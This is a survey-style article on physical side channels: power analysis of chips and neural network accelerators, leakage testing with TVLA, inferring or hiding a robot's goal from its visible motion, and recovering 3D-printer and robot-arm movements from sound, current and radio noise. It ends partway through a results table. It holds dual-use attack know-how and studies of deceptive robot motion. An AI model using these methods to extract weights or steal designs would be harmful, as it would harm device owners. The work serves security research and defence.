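# Side-channel leakage from robots and AI hardware: what power, heat, sound and motion reveal about the computation inside

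## What physical emissions are and how they carry information

A side channel is a physical by-product of a machine's operation that carries information the machine's designers did not mean to reveal. A processor draws slightly more current for some calculations than for others, so someone who records the current can infer something about the calculation. Cryptographers have studied these leaks in cipher machines and smart cards for decades. Researchers have since applied the same methods to 3D printers, robot arms and the chips that run neural networks, which are programs that multiply their inputs by large sets of learned numbers called weights.

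A small warehouse robot might have a wheeled base, one arm, and a battery that feeds a computer and a set of motor drivers. The drivers are circuits that switch the battery voltage on and off thousands of times a second to set the current in each motor. The computer gives off heat and magnetic fields, and its fan speeds up when the vision software has a lot to do. The motor drivers radiate radio noise at their switching frequency and at multiples of it. The motors hum, vibrate and warm up, and anyone in the aisle can see the robot move. The battery's main cable carries the combined current for all these parts, so a wheel motor starting up can easily obscure the computer's share. A recording of one emission over time is called a trace, and whoever makes the recording is called the observer, whether a thief or an auditor.

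### Why emissions follow activity

Almost every digital chip uses a technology called CMOS, in which a gate holds a 1 or a 0 as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitance. Turning a 0 into a 1 pulls charge from the supply, and turning it back dumps that charge to ground. One round trip costs an energy of C × V², so the switching power of a chip comes down to counting round trips. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual formula:

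P = αCV²f

P is the dynamic power in watts, α is the activity factor (the fraction of the circuit that switches in a clock cycle), C is the capacitance that the switching has to charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The wiring fixes C, and V and f change only when the chip's power management adjusts them. Over a few microseconds, then, only α varies, depending on which instruction the chip is executing and the numbers it is handling. The chip also draws static power, which equals V times a small current that flows through transistors even when they are idle. Engineers call this leakage current, but the term doesn't refer to leaked information. Static power is mostly constant, so the variation comes mainly from dynamic power.

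Operations and data both affect α, but to very different degrees. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) point out in *Introduction to differential power analysis* that a processor may use one circuit for an addition and another for loading a register, and that adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00. Differences between operations can be visible to the naked eye in a power trace. In one of their examples, a device computes with an RSA key by repeated squaring, with an extra multiplication only where the key has a 1. Multiplications drew more power than squarings, so a low bump followed by a high one marked a 1, a low bump alone marked a 0, and the key could be read from a single trace. The effect of data values is usually far smaller and takes statistics to detect.

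Current also produces a magnetic field whose strength is proportional to the current. A small loop of wire held near the chip picks up a voltage proportional to how fast that field changes, so it detects switching but not a steady current. Supply and return currents on a chip run close together in opposite directions, so their fields almost cancel at a distance. Observers therefore distinguish the near field, within millimetres or centimetres of the chip, from the far field, where only the radiated part of the signal remains.

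For the motors common in robots, torque is close to proportional to current: τ = kI, where τ is the torque, I is the current in the motor's windings and k is a constant of that motor. A motor with k = 0.1 newton-metres per ampere that draws 5 amperes produces 0.5 newton-metres of torque. The current in a joint motor therefore shows how hard the joint is working from moment to moment, but it combines the effects of gravity, friction and the weight of whatever the gripper holds. Current measured at the battery tracks torque less closely, because the motor driver lowers the voltage and raises the current between the battery and the motor.

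Temperature follows power slowly and smooths out rapid changes. When power steps up, the temperature of a simple object covers about 63% of the rise to its new level in one thermal time constant, T. When power swings regularly at frequency f, the resulting temperature swings are reduced by a factor of √(1 + (2πfT)²). With T = 1 second, the cut-off frequency, 1/(2πT), is about 0.16 Hz, or one swing every six seconds. Temperature swings at that frequency keep 71% of their full size, while those at 10 Hz keep under 2%. Activity at the megahertz rates of a processor clock produces no measurable temperature swing. Temperature can therefore show that a chip has been busy for the last several seconds, but not which bits flipped.

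### Counting bits

To infer data from power measurements, an observer must predict how much power each possible value would draw. Most of the literature uses two simple counts for this. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another. For example, when 11011001 overwrites 10110010, five bits change, so the distance is 5. The Hamming weight is the number of 1-bits in a single value, which for 10110010 is 4. Hamming distance follows directly from the physics of switching. Hamming weight works when the circuit resets its wires to zero between values, because the distance from 00000000 to any value is that value's weight. In correlation power analysis, an observer who knows the inputs guesses a secret number, computes the predicted count for every trace, and keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measured power.

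Both counts weight every bit equally, but in real circuits some bits affect power more than others. Kocher and colleagues describe an encryption circuit on an FPGA (a chip whose logic the user can rewire) that drew less power than average when a register received a zero byte, and even less when the new byte equalled the old one. In their experience, the two models are reasonable approximations for software on some 8-bit microcontrollers but are less accurate for larger processors. The computer in a robot is one of these larger processors, and a graphics processor in a data centre is even more clearly one.

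### From cipher machines to smart cards

*TEMPEST*, a declassified in-house history from the US National Security Agency, places the discovery of this kind of leakage in a Bell laboratory during the Second World War. A researcher testing a machine that enciphered teletype messages noticed that an oscilloscope across the room showed a spike each time the machine stepped, and found that he could read the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre in New York and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text. Bell built a shielded and filtered version of the machine, but the Signal Corps rejected it as too cumbersome and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. According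 to the same history, such signals can travel half a mile or more through the air, and a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes.

Research outside the secret services began in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck reconstructed the picture on a video display from its radiation, using equipment anyone could buy (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024, *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*). In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher extended the work from screens to computation by recovering secrets from the time an algorithm took to run. *Rosita++* (Shelton, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the first published use of a side channel against a cryptographic algorithm. In June 1998, Kocher announced on a mailing list that he and his colleagues had tried power analysis on a large number of smart cards and found every one vulnerable (Kocher, 1998).

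*Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) shows why such small leaks do so much damage. The attacker guesses one byte of the key and uses the guess to predict one bit inside the calculation for each recorded trace. The attacker then sorts the traces into two groups by that bit and subtracts one group's average from the other's. A wrong guess sorts the traces roughly at random, so the difference is nearly flat, while the right guess produces spikes wherever the chip handles that bit. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker tests 4,096 guesses instead of searching 2¹²⁸ keys. Neural network weights later became a target for the same method because they, too, are fixed numbers that a chip combines with changing inputs.

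### Instruments

How much an observer can learn from these emissions depends first on the instrument. A recording captures only frequencies up to half its sampling rate, and each instrument requires a certain kind of access. The rates below are typical.

| Instrument | Samples per second | What it can follow | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software telemetry (the device's own power, temperature and clock readings) | about 1 to 1,000 | phases of a workload | a program on the device |
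| Current clamp | thousands to millions | motor effort, total power draw | a reachable cable |
| Shunt resistor with oscilloscope | tens to hundreds of millions | single clock cycles on slower chips | a break in the supply line |
| Near-field probe with oscilloscope | up to a billion or more | switching in one region of a chip | millimetres to centimetres |
| Radio receiver | millions to tens of millions, around a chosen frequency | radiated signals | metres or more |
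| Microphone | 44,100 to 48,000 | sound up to about 22 to 24 kHz | usually the same room |
| Thermal camera | about 10 to 60 images | warming over seconds | line of sight |

A shunt is a small resistor in series with the chip, and the voltage across it is proportional to the current. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, written in 2011 and posted in 2015) suggests a 10-ohm shunt and a 5.60-volt supply for a 5-volt smart card that draws 10 to 110 milliamperes. The shunt then takes 0.1 to 1.1 volts, which leaves the card with 4.5 to 5.5 volts, the full range of its 10% tolerance. For an FPGA that draws more than an ampere, the paper suggests 0.3 ohms. It also calls for a measurement bandwidth of at least half the chip's clock rate when encryption runs in software, and for sampling at five times the bandwidth. By that rule, measuring a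 robot computer clocked at 1 GHz would take at least 2.5 billion samples per second.

Sampling faster does not help if the board has already smoothed the signal. Capacitors beside a processor supply its quickest bursts of current, so those bursts are blurred further up the supply line. Kocher and colleagues recommend measuring close to the chip and removing those capacitors where possible. A near-field probe avoids the problem by measuring the electromagnetic field at the chip itself. Horváth and colleagues moved one across the processor of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks in devices such as robots, and mapped where the signal at the clock frequency was strongest. With the graphics processor set to 76 MHz, they took a billion samples per second, or about 13 per clock cycle.

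Sound is easier to collect than to protect from interference. Most of the acoustic attacks that Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2023) review in *SoK* used ordinary audio rates of 44.1 or 48 kHz. The NSA history reports that a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording, but that ordinary soundproofing tiles helped the eavesdropper by removing echoes. Kocher and colleagues expected low-quality measurements from both thermal imaging and acoustics. They were writing about cryptographic keys, though, and a motor is much louder than a chip.

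### Noise and averaging

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the informative part of a trace divided by the variance of everything else. Kocher and colleagues report a smart-card experiment with enough data to calculate it. They recorded 4,000 encryptions with different random inputs and examined the readings at the instant the card fetched a particular table entry. They knew the key, so they could sort the traces by the last bit of that entry. The readings averaged 116.9 units (standard deviation 10.7) when the bit was 1 and 121.9 units (standard deviation 9.7) when it was 0. Two equally common values 5 units apart have a variance of 6.25. The remaining variance is about 104, so the SNR for this one bit is roughly 0.06, which means an observer can learn almost nothing about the bit from a single trace.

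An observer can reduce the noise by averaging N aligned traces of the same operation. The signal stays the same while independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of the noise falls by a factor of N and its standard deviation by √N. Averaging 100 traces cuts the noise to a tenth, and cutting it to a hundredth takes 10,000. With 2,000 smart-card traces in each group, the uncertainty of each average is only about 0.2 units, while the gap between the groups is 5. Traces can also be quick to collect. In another experiment in the same paper, one recording of an FPGA held 65,536 encryptions, and the whole attack, from capture to complete key, took 125 seconds.

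The square-root rule has conditions that are easier to meet in a laboratory than in a warehouse. The traces must line up in time, or averaging blurs the feature of interest as it reduces the noise. Horváth and colleagues had a pin on the board signal the start of each run to the oscilloscope. Without such a signal, an observer can shift each trace in time until it differs least from a reference trace. Averaging also doesn't remove disturbances that repeat in step with the computation. Finally, the secret must be the same in every trace. A model's weights are the same on every run, so an observer can keep collecting traces, but a camera image of a particular person may pass through the chip only once.

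### The standard test for leakage

Evaluators want to know whether a device leaks without having to try every possible attack on it. Their usual tool is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which grew out of the methodology of Goodwill and colleagues. The evaluator records two groups of traces that differ in what the device is processing, commonly one fixed input against random inputs, and interleaves the recordings so that slow drift in temperature affects both groups equally. At every point in time he then computes Welch's t-statistic:

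t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average readings of the two groups at that point, s₁² and s₂² their variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. The numerator is the gap between the averages, and the denominator is the uncertainty of that gap. The original document did not set a threshold. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) chose 4.5 in either direction and required the result to exceed it at the same moment in two independent data sets. Many later users omit the second data set, but the 4.5 threshold is still in use, for example in *SPARC* (2026), which looks for leaks in simulated processors before manufacture.

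*Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the 4.5 threshold a false-alarm probability of about 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ for a device that does not leak. That is strict for one measurement, but a trace contains thousands. Shelton and colleagues note that the threshold is meant for a single test, so false positives increase with the number of sample points. Across the 108,300 points that Mikulec and colleagues analysed, chance alone would produce about 0.7 crossings on average if the points were independent. Repeating the test on fresh data guards against this, because a chance crossing is unlikely to recur at the same point in the trace.

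Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *POLARIS* (2025), on protecting chip designs against power analysis, describes an implementation as protected "with 99.999% confidence" if t stays within the threshold. This misreads the figure, which is the chance that a leak-free device stays within the threshold at a given point. It doesn't measure how often a leaky device passes. With 2,000 traces per group, the smart card above has a t-value of about 15 and clearly fails. With 100 traces per group, the expected value is about 3.5, and the card would probably pass despite leaking just as much. *Rosita* (2019) gives 10,000 to 100,000 traces as the usual range, depending on the security level, and warns that a failure reveals little about whether anyone could exploit the leak.

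The t-test compares only averages, so it can miss some leaks no matter how many traces are collected. Mikulec and colleagues tested one neuron of a digit-recognising network on a microcontroller that shuffled the neuron's 784 multiplications into a new order on every run. In one configuration, with 25,000 traces per group, t never reached the 4.5 threshold. A test that compares whole distributions, set to the same false-alarm rate, crossed its threshold at three points. Using the two strongest peaks from that test and 50,000 traces, they recovered the exponent of one weight, which gives its rough size. The t-test's peaks did not lead to the exponent. The result is a useful warning, but the evidence is thin, because 0.7 crossings would be expected by chance and the range they assumed for the weight allows only 14 possible exponents.

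### Who is listening

What an observer can recover depends on how close he can get to the device. Someone who can touch it can cut the supply line, solder in a resistor, lay a probe on the chip and choose the inputs. Most of the strongest published results assume this level of access. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues threats to embedded devices, rates the evidence for power analysis as "Proof of Concept" in its entry *TID-101*. The entry gives the example of recovering an encryption key from an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist's microcontroller board, and lists no vulnerability in any named product.

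Someone nearby can use a microphone, a camera or a radio receiver, but picks up only the signals still detectable at that distance. Someone running software on the device needs no instrument and can be on another continent, but gets only the readings that the operating system provides. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) instead puts every attack that needs physical proximity in one class and reserves "remote" for software that reads built-in sensors. That is sensible enough for a chip on a bench. For a robot, it is worth separating attackers who can touch the device from those who are only nearby, because the people it works among can stand two metres away all day but would never get the chance to open its case.

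All three observers measure emissions the machine produces anyway. If an attacker plants a program that deliberately modulates an emission, he controls both the sender and the receiver, and Wang and colleagues class that as a covert channel rather than a side channel.

An observer can also combine these positions. In a profiled attack, the observer buys an identical device and records labelled traces from it before approaching the target. Horváth and colleagues assume such an observer, who after this preparation needs only one trace to tell which of 15 known network designs is running. However, their experiment used the same Jetson Nano as both the practice device and the target, so it avoided the differences between units that a real observer would have to overcome.

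## What a robot's visible movement tells an observer about its plan

A camera above the floor can record a robot's every trip, with no need for a probe or an antenna. The observer usually wants to learn the robot's goal, meaning the shelf, room or person it is heading for. The planner, the program that chooses the route, has normally fixed that goal before the robot moves. The observer can infer it by testing candidate goals against the recorded movement, much as an attacker tests candidate keys to find the one in a smart card.

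### Inferring the goal from part of a path

Roboticists first wrote this inference down to help people who work beside robots, not to spy on the machines. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people tend to run together. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Their model assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, which means keeping some cost, such as distance, as low as it can. The probability of a goal G is then

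P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to G) + cheapest total cost to G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gave G before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes this score for every candidate goal and divides each score by the total. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive the formula from Bayes' rule. They set the probability of seeing this path, if G is the goal, to the share of all routes to G that begin with it, giving less efficient routes exponentially less weight. Summing over every route is impractical, so they approximate each sum using only its most efficient route.

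The exponent is minus the detour, which is the extra cost the robot will have incurred if G is its goal. Suppose that cost is distance, and that two shelves, A and B, are each 5 units from the start and equally likely. The robot travels 2 units and is then 3 from A and 4.5 from B. For A, the whole trip is 2 + 3 = 5 units, so there is no detour and the score is e⁰ = 1. For B, it is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 units, so the detour is 1.5 and the score is e^−1.5, or about 0.22. The probability that the robot is heading for A is therefore 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 82%, with less than half the trip done.

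That figure depends on the assumptions behind it. If the observer knows that nine trips in ten go to B, the same 2 units give A a probability of only 33%. Halving every distance lowers A's probability from 82% to 68%, because B's detour is now only 0.75. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) divides the cost by a number λ that grows with the observer's inattention. In the original example, setting λ to 3 lowers A's probability to 62%, and it approaches 50% as λ increases further.

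People follow the model only loosely. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and asked some of them to stop a video as soon as they knew which of two nearby objects a dot, a robot arm or a human arm was reaching for. On a score that combined speed and correctness, the motion that the model rated more legible averaged 6.75 and the direct reach 5.73, against 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. One difficulty was that people disagreed about what an efficient robot would do. The researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot arm to move and got five different answers. An observer with a log of the robot's earlier trips can see which routes it normally takes, so they have less need to guess.

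### How a planner raises or lowers the probability

A planner that can compute the observer's guess can also choose a path to change it. Given the distances in the example, the two shelves are about 64° apart as seen from the start. The table shows what happens when the robot, heading for A, travels its first 2 units in one of five directions and then drives straight there.

| First 2 units | Probability of A after 2 units | Whole trip | Extra distance |
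|---|---|---|---|
| 20° wide of A, away from B | 88% | 5.2 units | 4% |
| Straight towards A | 82% | 5.0 units | none |
| Midway between A and B | 50% | 5.5 units | 9% |
| Straight towards B | 18% | 6.5 units | 30% |
| 20° wide of B, away from A | 12% | 7.2 units | 44% |

If a robot could be heading for either A or B, it can show that its goal is A by swinging wide on the side away from B. This makes the goal clearer than driving straight to A does, because the swing lengthens a trip to B more than a trip to A. To plan such motion, Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by the probability an observer would give the true goal, averaged along the path with more weight on earlier moments. The planner starts from the direct path and bends it step by step to raise the score.

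The formula doesn't penalise strange routes, which becomes a problem when a planner optimises heavily for legibility. The cost so far is the same for every candidate goal, so it cancels when the observer divides by the sum, and only the robot's present position affects the result. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two goals and a cost based on squared speed, the planner can keep widening the path without limit, so they cap the path's total cost. In a test of seven caps with 297 usable responses, legibility peaked at a moderate cap. In a follow-up, people who watched the first half of the widest path were less sure of the goal and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object.

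A planner can reverse the same calculation to hide a robot's goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot. In 67% of cases the path exaggerated the motion towards the wrong goal, as in the last row of the table. Less often, the path switched back and forth between goals or stayed ambiguous until the end. The researchers made each of the three strategies an objective for a planner to optimise and tested the results on 313 people online. Exaggeration fooled the most viewers, followed by ambiguity. Exaggeration also worked on a physical robot arm with seven joints, where viewers explained the misleading reach as the efficient one.

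Deceptive motion loses much of its effect when repeated. If a robot choosing between two goals always feints towards the wrong one, an observer who notices can infer the goal as easily as from honest motion. Dragan and colleagues found that exaggeration worked best for a single encounter but stopped being effective when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly. They model repeated encounters as a game in which the human chooses whether to trust the motion, and the robot's best policy is to feint at random half the time. The observer then learns nothing from the feint, but the robot loses the advantage it had in the first encounter. More recent planners use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path in small steps. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes diffusion planners that can vary motion continuously from ambiguous to distinct, so a designer can choose how much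 to reveal.

### Friendly and hostile observers

Most of this work assumes one observer who sees the whole path. A warehouse robot may need to show its human colleagues where it is going while hiding this from a visitor's camera, and none of these observers can see the entire floor. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem with several observers, each of whom sees one region and has a weight between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). Legibility is again the time-weighted average probability of the true goal, but it is computed only from the part of the path the observer can see. Illegibility is 1 minus legibility. The best path maximises the weighted sum of legibility to friendly observers and illegibility to hostile ones.

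The planner, DUBIOUS, starts from a straight line of 40 points. In each of 1,000 rounds it generates 100 randomly disturbed versions of the path, calculates a penalty for every point, and shifts the path towards the versions with lower penalties. This method works even though the penalty changes abruptly at the edges of the viewing regions. For hostile observers, the designer chooses in advance between a decoy strategy, which makes a wrong goal look more probable, and an avoidance strategy, which adds a large penalty for entering the hostile region. The scores below measure legibility, so they should be high for the friendly observer and low for the hostile one.

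| Views and weights | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping views (+1, −1) | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Hostile view inside friendly view (+0.25, −1) | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |
| Friendly view inside hostile view (+1, −0.25) | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
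| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |

When the observers' views only partly overlapped, the planner could keep the friendly observer informed while avoiding the hostile one. When one view lay inside the other, the decoy made the goal harder to read for both observers almost equally. In the last scene, the friendly observer had four times the weight of the hostile one, yet the planned path made the goal harder for the friendly observer to read than a straight line did. Putting the two observers' scores into the problem's own objective gives 0.54 for the planned path and 0.57 for the straight line, so the planned path was slightly worse overall. A likely reason is that DUBIOUS rewards belief in the decoy, which isn't quite the same as the illegibility in the objective.

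The zero for avoidance also overstates how well it hides the goal. Yammanuru and colleagues assign a probability of 0 to the true goal when an observer sees nothing. A real observer would still have a prior, which is one third for each of three equally likely goals. He might also learn something from the robot's absence if the direct route to one of the goals crosses his view. Staying out of a camera's sight also doesn't stop the motors from giving off sound and radio noise.

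All these results come from a flat simulated world without obstacles, where the observers stand still and the planner knows exactly where each one is looking and whether it is an ally or an adversary. The simulated observers also use the same formula that DUBIOUS uses to plan, so the scores don't show whether a person would be fooled. The optimiser needed tuning by hand and produced increasingly extreme paths when it ran for more rounds. The work shows that viewing regions change which path is best, but it is not yet a method for hiding a real robot's destination.

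### When the observer knows the plan

So far the observer has known the robot's possible goals and wanted to learn which one it had. If the observer knows the robot's plan, its movement can also reveal what its sensors detected. A plan specifies what to do after each possible sensor reading, so the observer can sometimes work backwards from the action to the reading.

Zhang, Shell and O'Kane (2018), in *What does my knowing your plans tell me?*, give the example of a wheelchair that drives itself to whatever destination its user names. It uses motion sensors in the bedrooms to avoid entering occupied ones. A therapist needs to confirm that the user gets out to the front or back yard each day, but the user has a guest and doesn't want to disclose which bedroom the guest is in. In a slightly simplified version of the paper's plan, the chair always checks the master bedroom first, cuts through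 it if it is empty and takes the hallway if it is not. The route alone wouldn't reveal where the guest is sleeping, but an observer who also knows the plan and knows there is a guest can work it out.

The general rule is one of elimination. The observer lists every sequence of actions and readings that fits what he saw, then strikes out those that the building makes impossible and those that the disclosed plan could never produce. Disclosing the plan harms privacy only to the extent that it lets him strike out more. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four degrees of knowledge:

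- the exact plan
- a finite list of plans that includes the real one
- only that the robot is following some plan that reaches its goal
- nothing beyond what the building and the robot allow

The test used a model of the house with 12 states and a plan with 8 states. The observer could tell different sensor readings apart, but not the chair's actions. The privacy requirement held when the observer knew only the layout but failed when the observer had the exact plan.

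An owner can therefore publish a vaguer plan without lying, as long as it includes everything the robot might do. Zhang and colleagues left finding such a plan automatically to later work, and for some tasks no plan is enough. In *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems*, Zhang and Shell (2018) study a robot that follows a panda while poachers read everything the robot records. The robot must locate the panda precisely enough to help wardens but too vaguely to help poachers. Zhang and Shell prove that for some combinations of panda speed, sensor and required precision, no strategy can meet both demands indefinitely, even though the demands are compatible in principle.

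### The cost of concealment

Added distance is the easiest drawback to calculate. In the two-shelf example, keeping the observer at 50% until the robot is level with the shelves, halfway between them, lengthens the trip by 38%, to 6.9 units. Driving to B before turning to A more than doubles the original distance, to 10.3 units. A longer trip also takes more time and battery charge, and gives the observer more movement to watch. Yammanuru and colleagues report no path lengths, so their results don't show how much distance DUBIOUS adds to achieve its lower scores.

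Misleading motion may also make people near the robot trust it less. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before a robot arm reached it. After the arm had misled them once, they rated it a better adversary and trusted it less, although five of the 12 thought the misleading motion was unintentional. In ordinary shared work, people seem to prefer motion that makes the robot's goal clear. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) cites a 2015 user study in which people significantly preferred such legible motion to motion that was merely functional or predictable.

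In hallway experiments by Goyal and colleagues, people benefited when a robot signalled which side it would pass on, but not when it signalled its destination. In the first experiment, 45 people walked back and forth along a corridor 2 metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way, using five different controllers. When the robot avoided collisions without signalling its intentions, people changed speed more abruptly than when it signalled a side, and some called it "hard to predict". The controller that signalled the destination produced the most abrupt walking of the five, and people rated it less competent than the two that signalled a side and adapted to the walker. In a second experiment, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

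The study suggests that the drawbacks of deception depend on what the robot conceals, though it doesn't measure them, because none of these controllers tried to hide anything. Someone in a corridor needs to know whether to step left or right, while an observer interested in the robot's errand wants to know where it will stop. A planner could in principle make it obvious which side the robot will pass on and keep its destination ambiguous, at least until the robot has to turn towards its goal.

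## Sound, current and radio noise from moving machines, 2016 to 2026

A planner can alter a robot's path to mislead someone watching by camera, but the motors' sound, magnetic field and current still vary with every movement, including the misleading ones. Researchers first exploited this on 3D printers, where the movements are the secret, because anyone who recovers the print head's path can print a copy of the object. Wang and colleagues trace a precedent in office printers to 1991, when Briol showed that the noise of a matrix printer carries substantial information about the text.

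### How a stepper motor gives away a movement

A typical desktop 3D printer melts a plastic filament and lays it down in layers. It follows a file of G-code commands, most of which move the head to a new position at a given speed while feeding out filament. Stepper motors carry out these commands. They turn in fixed increments, so the controller can place the head by counting steps, without measuring its position.

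Gatlin, Belikovetsky and colleagues explain in *Encryption is Futile* (2021) how the current encodes the movement. Each motor has two sets of windings, called phases, and the controller feeds an alternating current to each. Every positive or negative peak on either phase moves the motor one step. The rate of the peaks therefore gives the speed, their number gives the distance, and the order in which the phases peak gives the direction. On their printer, a LulzBot Taz 6, six steps move the head 1 mm horizontally, so at 50 mm per second the motor makes 300 steps a second. Each full cycle of current has four peaks across the two phases, so the current alternates at 75 Hz.

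The magnetic field around the motor follows the same cycle, and the pitch of its sound rises with the step rate. Direction is harder to hear because a motor sounds almost the same running backwards. A microphone also picks up all the motors at once, so the observer has to tell the axes apart by small differences in how each one makes the frame vibrate. *QuietPrint* (2026), which proposes a defence against this eavesdropping, lists the nozzle fans as the other main source of noise.

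### From polygons to whole objects

Gatlin and colleagues credit the first practical attack to Al Faruque and colleagues, who in 2016 recorded a printer's motors as it made a simple polygon. Their model picked the right axis 78.35% of the time and misjudged the length of movements by 17.82%. Two other groups used smartphones that year. *Decoding Intellectual Property* (2024) reports that Song and colleagues' software first decided whether the head was changing layers or moving within one, and then whether it was moving along X or Y. Their average error was 5.87%, though they doubted that the measure was meaningful. Hojjati and colleagues combined sound with readings from the phone's magnetometer and had a person correct the errors. Their reconstructed lines had gaps of 0.5 to 4.2 mm at the ends. Both smartphone studies rebuilt only outlines, without the internal lattice (infill) that most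 real prints contain.

Gatlin and colleagues removed much of the guesswork by measuring current at the motors. They assumed the attacker was a dishonest printing company that could not decrypt the design it received but could open the printer. They put two current clamps on each motor, one per phase, so they always knew which axis was moving. A single clamp on the mains cable would have mixed the currents of all the motors and the heaters. Their software filtered out high-frequency noise, found the peaks, and checked their order against the only two sequences a working motor can produce. When a missing or duplicated peak broke the sequence, the software looked for the most plausible peaks to add or delete. Counting steps gave the position of the print head, and the filament motor's current showed when the head was printing and when it was only travelling.

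They tested the method on ten objects with ordinary infill, from a 10 mm cube to a model rabbit that took five hours to print. The cube and a throwing star came out perfectly. On average, 0.79% of the steps lay in stretches where the firing order had broken down, and the worst case was a chess rook at 1.7%. These percentages make the attack look more accurate than it is, because one miscounted step can shift everything that follows by 0.16 mm. A drift of one to four steps barely showed in the body of a model octopus but would probably have ruined its raised hand. The method also can't distinguish an object from the temporary supports printed under its overhangs.

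*Turning Hearsay into Discovery* (2025) extends the power attack to an industrial printer, again with sensors on the individual actuators. Industrial printers matter as targets because desktop printers make few objects whose designs are worth stealing. The attack combines several traces to improve the result, an idea borrowed from differential power analysis. The best reconstruction contained 90.29% of the original object's volume.

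In *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack*, Jamarani, Afroze and colleagues (2026) again used phones, hiding two of them 60 cm from the print bed of a LulzBot printer. Each phone took 44,100 sound samples and 100 magnetic readings a second. At 100 readings a second, the magnetometer can follow current cycles only up to 50 Hz, which corresponds to about 33 mm per second on Gatlin and colleagues' printer, so the microphones have to supply most of the detail on faster moves. The researchers aligned the recordings, cut them into short windows, and trained a neural network to label each window as idle or as movement in one of six directions. They kept each print entirely in the training set or entirely in the validation set, so the network could not score well by remembering a particular session.

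For a key-shaped object, 98.89% of the reconstructed command lines matched the original to within a set tolerance. The paper doesn't state the tolerance, so it's hard to know how accurate a copy would be. The researchers repeated the attack on another printer of the same model in a different room, with the phones 65 and 70 cm away, and matched about 98% of the lines for a gear, a set of turbine blades and a wrench. In the first room, a much quieter printer ran beside the target, so the experiment doesn't show whether the phones could separate the sounds of two equally loud machines.

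They also measured accuracy at different distances, using 12 prints at each. It averaged 98.4% at 60 cm, 98.0% at 70 cm, 92.4% at 75 cm and 78.8% at 1 metre. Something else in the set-up probably changed between 70 and 75 cm, because spreading alone should weaken sound by about 0.6 decibels over that distance, but the reported signal-to-noise ratio fell by 6.3 decibels. The distance at which accuracy drops sharply may therefore be particular to this experiment. Printer owners can try to mask the sound or alter the print path, although *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers* (2026) reports that noise cancellation does not stop such attacks.

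### Listening to a small robot arm

Some desktop robot arms use the same motors. In *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel*, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022) used a smartphone 30 cm away to record a uArm Swift Pro, which is 28 cm tall and has three steppers. They picked up the arm's radio noise in *Reconstructing Robot Operations via Radio-Frequency Side-Channel* (2022). In both studies the classifier chose among seven movements along X, Y, Z or some combination of them. The baseline movement was 1 mm at 12.5 mm per second.

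The acoustic attack reduced each recording to 21 numbers. Seven describe general properties such as loudness and how the sound's energy is distributed across frequencies. The other 14, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, summarise the spectrum on a scale that approximates human hearing. A small neural network then predicted the movement from these numbers. The data set held about 27,200 recordings of single movements, with a fifth set aside for testing.

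For the radio attack, the researchers placed a 113 mm antenna near the arm's base, at an unstated distance, and sampled its signal 2 million times a second. They kept frequencies from 10 to 500 kHz, averaged the strength at each frequency over time, and compressed the result to 14 numbers. They then sorted the recordings with a support vector machine, which separates classes by drawing boundaries between them. This study used about 7,800 recordings of single movements.

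In the table below, precision is how often the classifier was right when it predicted a given movement, and recall is how often it recognized that movement when it occurred.

| Movement | Sound, precision | Sound, recall | Radio, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76% | 81% | 100% |
| Y | 77% | 78% | 93% |
| Z | 61% | 71% | 100% |
| X and Y | 78% | 80% | 89% |
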